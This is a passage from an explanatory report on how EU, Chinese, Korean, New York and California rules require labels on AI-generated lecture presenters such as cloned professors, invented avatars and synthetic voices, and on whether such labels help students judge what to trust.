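The Act defines a deep fake as an image, sound recording or video that AI has generated or manipulated, that resembles an existing person, object, place, entity or event, and that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". A cloned professor fairly clearly fits this definition. An invented avatar is a less certain case, and a synthetic voice over slides is the least certain.

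A realistic clone of a professor almost certainly counts as a deep fake. One of the Commission's examples is a video in which a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulates employees on the year's results, and a lecture is also a message from a known person to a familiar audience. The professor's consent doesn't change this, because the definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. The accuracy of the lesson doesn't change it either, because students could still wrongly believe they were watching a recording of their professor.

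A university probably could not rely on a first-week announcement about the clone to argue that students no longer expect the videos to be authentic. Audience expectations matter under the guidelines, and the Commission accepts that ordinary special effects are unlikely to mislead film audiences. But it considers digital replicas of actors likely to mislead them, even in a film. Some students will also have missed the announcement.

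The line between a deep fake and ordinary editing still depends on the individual case, according to *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026). Removing background noise from a real lecture doesn't create a deep fake. Using a cloned voice to replace one wrong sentence may create one if the change matters to viewers, because it alters what the professor appears to have said.

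It is unclear whether the word "existing" covers invented avatars, since an avatar that resembles nobody in particular doesn't seem to resemble an existing person. The Commission reads the word more broadly to include people who could plausibly exist, and it specifically mentions realistic AI-generated human avatars. It reasons that a convincing imaginary person can also deceive people. However, the Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union could read the word more narrowly.

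To count as a deep fake, the avatar must also be realistic enough to mislead. A photorealistic woman in an office probably qualifies, while a cartoon owl teaching fractions doesn't. The Commission considers that it may be enough for the avatar to mislead part of the expected audience, such as children or people who know little about AI, so a university can't assume that an avatar is exempt because most students recognise it as AI-generated.

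Whether an AI-generated voice over slides needs a label depends partly on whose voice it seems to be. The definition of a deep fake covers audio, and the Commission gives the cloned voices of a podcast's regular presenters as an example. A clone of the lecturer's voice is very similar, so it should carry a label.

Like an invented avatar, a natural-sounding stock voice could be a deep fake because it resembles a person who could exist. But in one example from the guidelines, replicating a voice for fictional characters in an audiobook is not a deep fake if nobody is deceived about who the narrators are. Students may not care who reads slides aloud, or they may assume that their lecturer found someone to do it, and it is unclear from the guidelines which of these matters. An obviously robotic voice is unlikely to count as a deep fake.

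A teacher can avoid the uncertainty by labelling all three, because Article 50 doesn't forbid an unnecessary label. The Commission's icon page has suitable wording for the last case, "voices generated with", followed by the basic icon.

### Rules outside the EU

The other laws differ mainly in who must act. This matters more to a school than the size of the fine.

| Law | In effect since | Who has the main duty | Penalty |
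|---|---|---|---|
| China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content | 1 September 2025 | AI services, platforms and people who post content | Set by other laws |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | Businesses that offer AI products or services | Up to 30 million won |
| New York's General Business Law, section 396-b | 9 June 2026 | Advertisers | $1,000, then $5,000 for each later violation |
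| California's AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | AI services with more than one million monthly users | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |

China has the broadest rules. A service that generates realistic faces or voices must label its output, and videos need one label in the opening frame and another near the player. A national standard requires the label in the video to stay on screen for at least two seconds. Platforms must check uploads for hidden marks and add their own notices, and users must declare synthetic content when they post it. A user can ask a service for an unlabelled copy but then becomes responsible for labelling it.

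Chinese platforms must also distinguish between content that is AI-generated, possibly AI-generated and suspected of being AI-generated. This is more honest than claiming certainty, but Gong and colleagues found that ambiguous labels can put viewers off. The Measures have no general exemption for education. However, China's earlier rules on generative AI don't cover schools that use the technology without offering it to the public, so a course on a university's internal website may fall outside them.

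New York's law covers only advertisements, and only performers who aren't recognisable as any identifiable real performer. Audio advertisements are exempt. A university that put an invented avatar in a recruitment advertisement would need to include a conspicuous notice. A clone of a real professor in the same advertisement would fall outside this law, though other laws limit the use of a person's likeness. The law wouldn't require a label for either presenter in an ordinary lecture.

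California's act requires large AI services to embed hidden marks, provide a free detection tool and offer users the option of a visible label. A university that makes an avatar lecture can therefore decline the visible label without breaking this law. From January 2027, large online platforms must also let users see the provenance information they find in a file, which could make some of the hidden marks useful to viewers.

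South Korea's act requires AI businesses to label generative output and to make clear when realistic sound, images or video are artificial. A university that uses a commercial avatar tool for its own lectures is probably a user of AI rather than an AI business, so the duty would fall on the supplier. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Neither this act nor California's has an exemption for education, but few schools would need one.

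### Do labels achieve what the laws are for?

European officials give several reasons for the rules. ComplexDiscovery's *Europe's AI labeling rules arrive with a voluntary code* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called knowing whether AI made something "a right". The Commission also expects transparency to help people make informed decisions and adjust their trust to suit the content.

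Labels can satisfy the right to know if people notice them. A small line like the one most German readers missed or forgot would not be enough. It might not satisfy the guidelines either, because the Commission rejects notices that people can easily overlook in normal conditions. But the Commission sets no minimum share of viewers who must notice a label.

Labels protect people from deception less reliably, because the people most intent on deceiving have the least reason to use them. When honest producers label their videos, the remaining fakes can become more convincing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 videos have synthetic presenters and none is labelled. A viewer who knows this should think any given presenter has a 20% chance of being synthetic. If the producers of 15 synthetic videos add labels, 5 of the 85 unlabelled videos are synthetic, or about 6%. Viewers are right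 to trust the unlabelled videos more on average, but that added trust extends to the 5 deceptive ones too.

Warnings do weaken the influence of fake videos, which is a reason to enforce the rules against deceptive ones.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that labels improve judgement. Labels made discernment worse in the trials by Lin and Zhang and by Gamage and colleagues. Neither trial used a lecture, and the effect might differ where students can check a textbook, but there is no good evidence that a bare label on a lesson helps students judge which parts to trust. The Code describes the label as information about origin, not trustworthiness, which is less than the Commission hopes for.

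### The case for requiring labels even if ratings fall

Lower ratings after disclosure are not necessarily a harm if students had trusted the lecture because they mistakenly thought a person was presenting it. Students may also have paid for contact with a teacher, or may object to the technology itself, and they can't ask for something different if they don't know the presenter is AI-generated.

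Labels may also reduce learning, as they did slightly in the CDC experiment, but no trial has found this loss with a labelled avatar. If it did occur, it would make more sense to try to make up for it with practice questions or a better explanation than to hide that the presenter is AI-generated.

A legal requirement also protects schools that are open about their use of AI. If a label slightly reduces credibility, a training company that uses one voluntarily looks worse than a competitor that doesn't. Each company then has a reason to stay silent, even if all of them would prefer everyone to be honest. A rule that applies to everyone removes the advantage of staying silent, but only if the authorities find and penalise those who ignore it. The risk of being found out gives schools another reason to comply.

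### The case against bare labels

The same "AI" label appears on a lecture that an expert wrote and checked and on one that nobody read before publication. A real professor can read an unchecked chatbot script on camera without triggering the deep-fake rule, while the professor's AI clone must carry a label even if the professor wrote every word. The label is therefore a poor guide to which lecture is more reliable, and it can penalise the better one.

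AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program on algorithms in society, made a related objection to the draft Code, arguing that the proposed label served mainly as a warning and gave no information about how AI was used.

Defenders of the rule can reply that the law targets impersonation and sets only a minimum, so schools can add who wrote the lesson. The likely loss of credibility is also modest, and the British experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests it may shrink as people get used to AI. The label is still unfair to careful teachers, but given these replies, that is a reason to improve it rather than abandon it.

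The other objection is that people don't read labels. If nobody sees the notice, the school has met its legal duty without informing anyone. Making it larger or repeating it can help, but may distract students from the lesson.

Even a label that most students ignore has some value, because those who care can find out. Requiring the label also gives students grounds for complaint if a school leaves it off, and gives inspectors something to check. These benefits are weaker than informed trust, and they don't justify a tiny caption when a clearer notice would take almost no extra effort. A school could ask students to click past one short notice before their first avatar lecture and then keep a small label on the screen.

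### Comparing four kinds of disclosure

The laws mostly regulate whether a notice appears, so a school still has a choice about what to put in it.

| Design | Example | Evidence | Enough for a deep fake under EU rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity only | "AI-generated presenter" | Usually a small loss of credibility, with no proven gain in judgement | Yes, if clear and timely |
| What the AI did and who checked it | "AI-generated presenter. Dr Lee wrote and checked the script." | Mixed, and untested with a lecture | Yes, if clear and timely |
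| Persuasive purpose | "AI-generated presenter. The maker of this drug paid for the video." | A detailed notice about a chatbot's purpose roughly halved persuasion | Yes, if it also discloses the AI |
| One notice per course | "Some lectures in this course use AI-generated presenters." | No direct trial | Probably not by itself |

A disclosure that only identifies the presenter as AI-generated is the easiest design to read and the least informative, but viewers may not want to know more.

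A disclosure that says what the AI did and who checked the lesson can correct the assumption that AI did the whole job. Such wording has had mixed results. In the trial with Russian-speaking students, the version that restored most of the lost trust told readers that a person had edited the text.

A label saying that a teacher has checked an AI-written lesson is useful only if the teacher actually checked it. Suppose that 10 of every 100 AI-written lessons contain a serious mistake. If teachers read the lessons properly and correct 8 of those 10, the error rate falls to 2% and the labelled lessons deserve more trust. If teachers approve them without reading, the rate stays at 10% and the label makes students trust the mistakes more. A school that uses such a label should name the person responsible and keep a record of the check, much as the EU's exception for reviewed text requires someone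 to take editorial responsibility.

More detail than this may not help. AlgoSoc's submission said that overly complex information can lead people to ignore a warning, and recommended testing labels with users first. PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* (2026) reports a practitioner's summary of research in which long disclosures, with tool names and descriptions of the oversight process, reduced readers' trust more than brief ones. This evidence is second-hand and concerns reading, and lower trust isn't always bad. Still, few students need to know which program animated the face, so a school can put that in the video's description and keep the responsible teacher's name on the screen.

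A notice stating a video's purpose is most useful when its maker has something to gain from changing the viewer's mind, as in a sponsored health lesson. None of the laws compared here requires this notice for a recorded synthetic presenter, though other rules may require advertisers to identify themselves. In the British chatbot trial, such a notice made people much harder to persuade. The effect would probably be smaller for a video whose maker had not tried to hide its purpose.

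One notice per course is the least intrusive option, but it probably fails the EU's requirement to disclose each deep fake to each viewer. It works better as a supplement that explains the labels on individual videos. A school that promises to label every synthetic presenter must also label the older avatar videos that the law lets it leave unlabeled, or the promise will mislead students.
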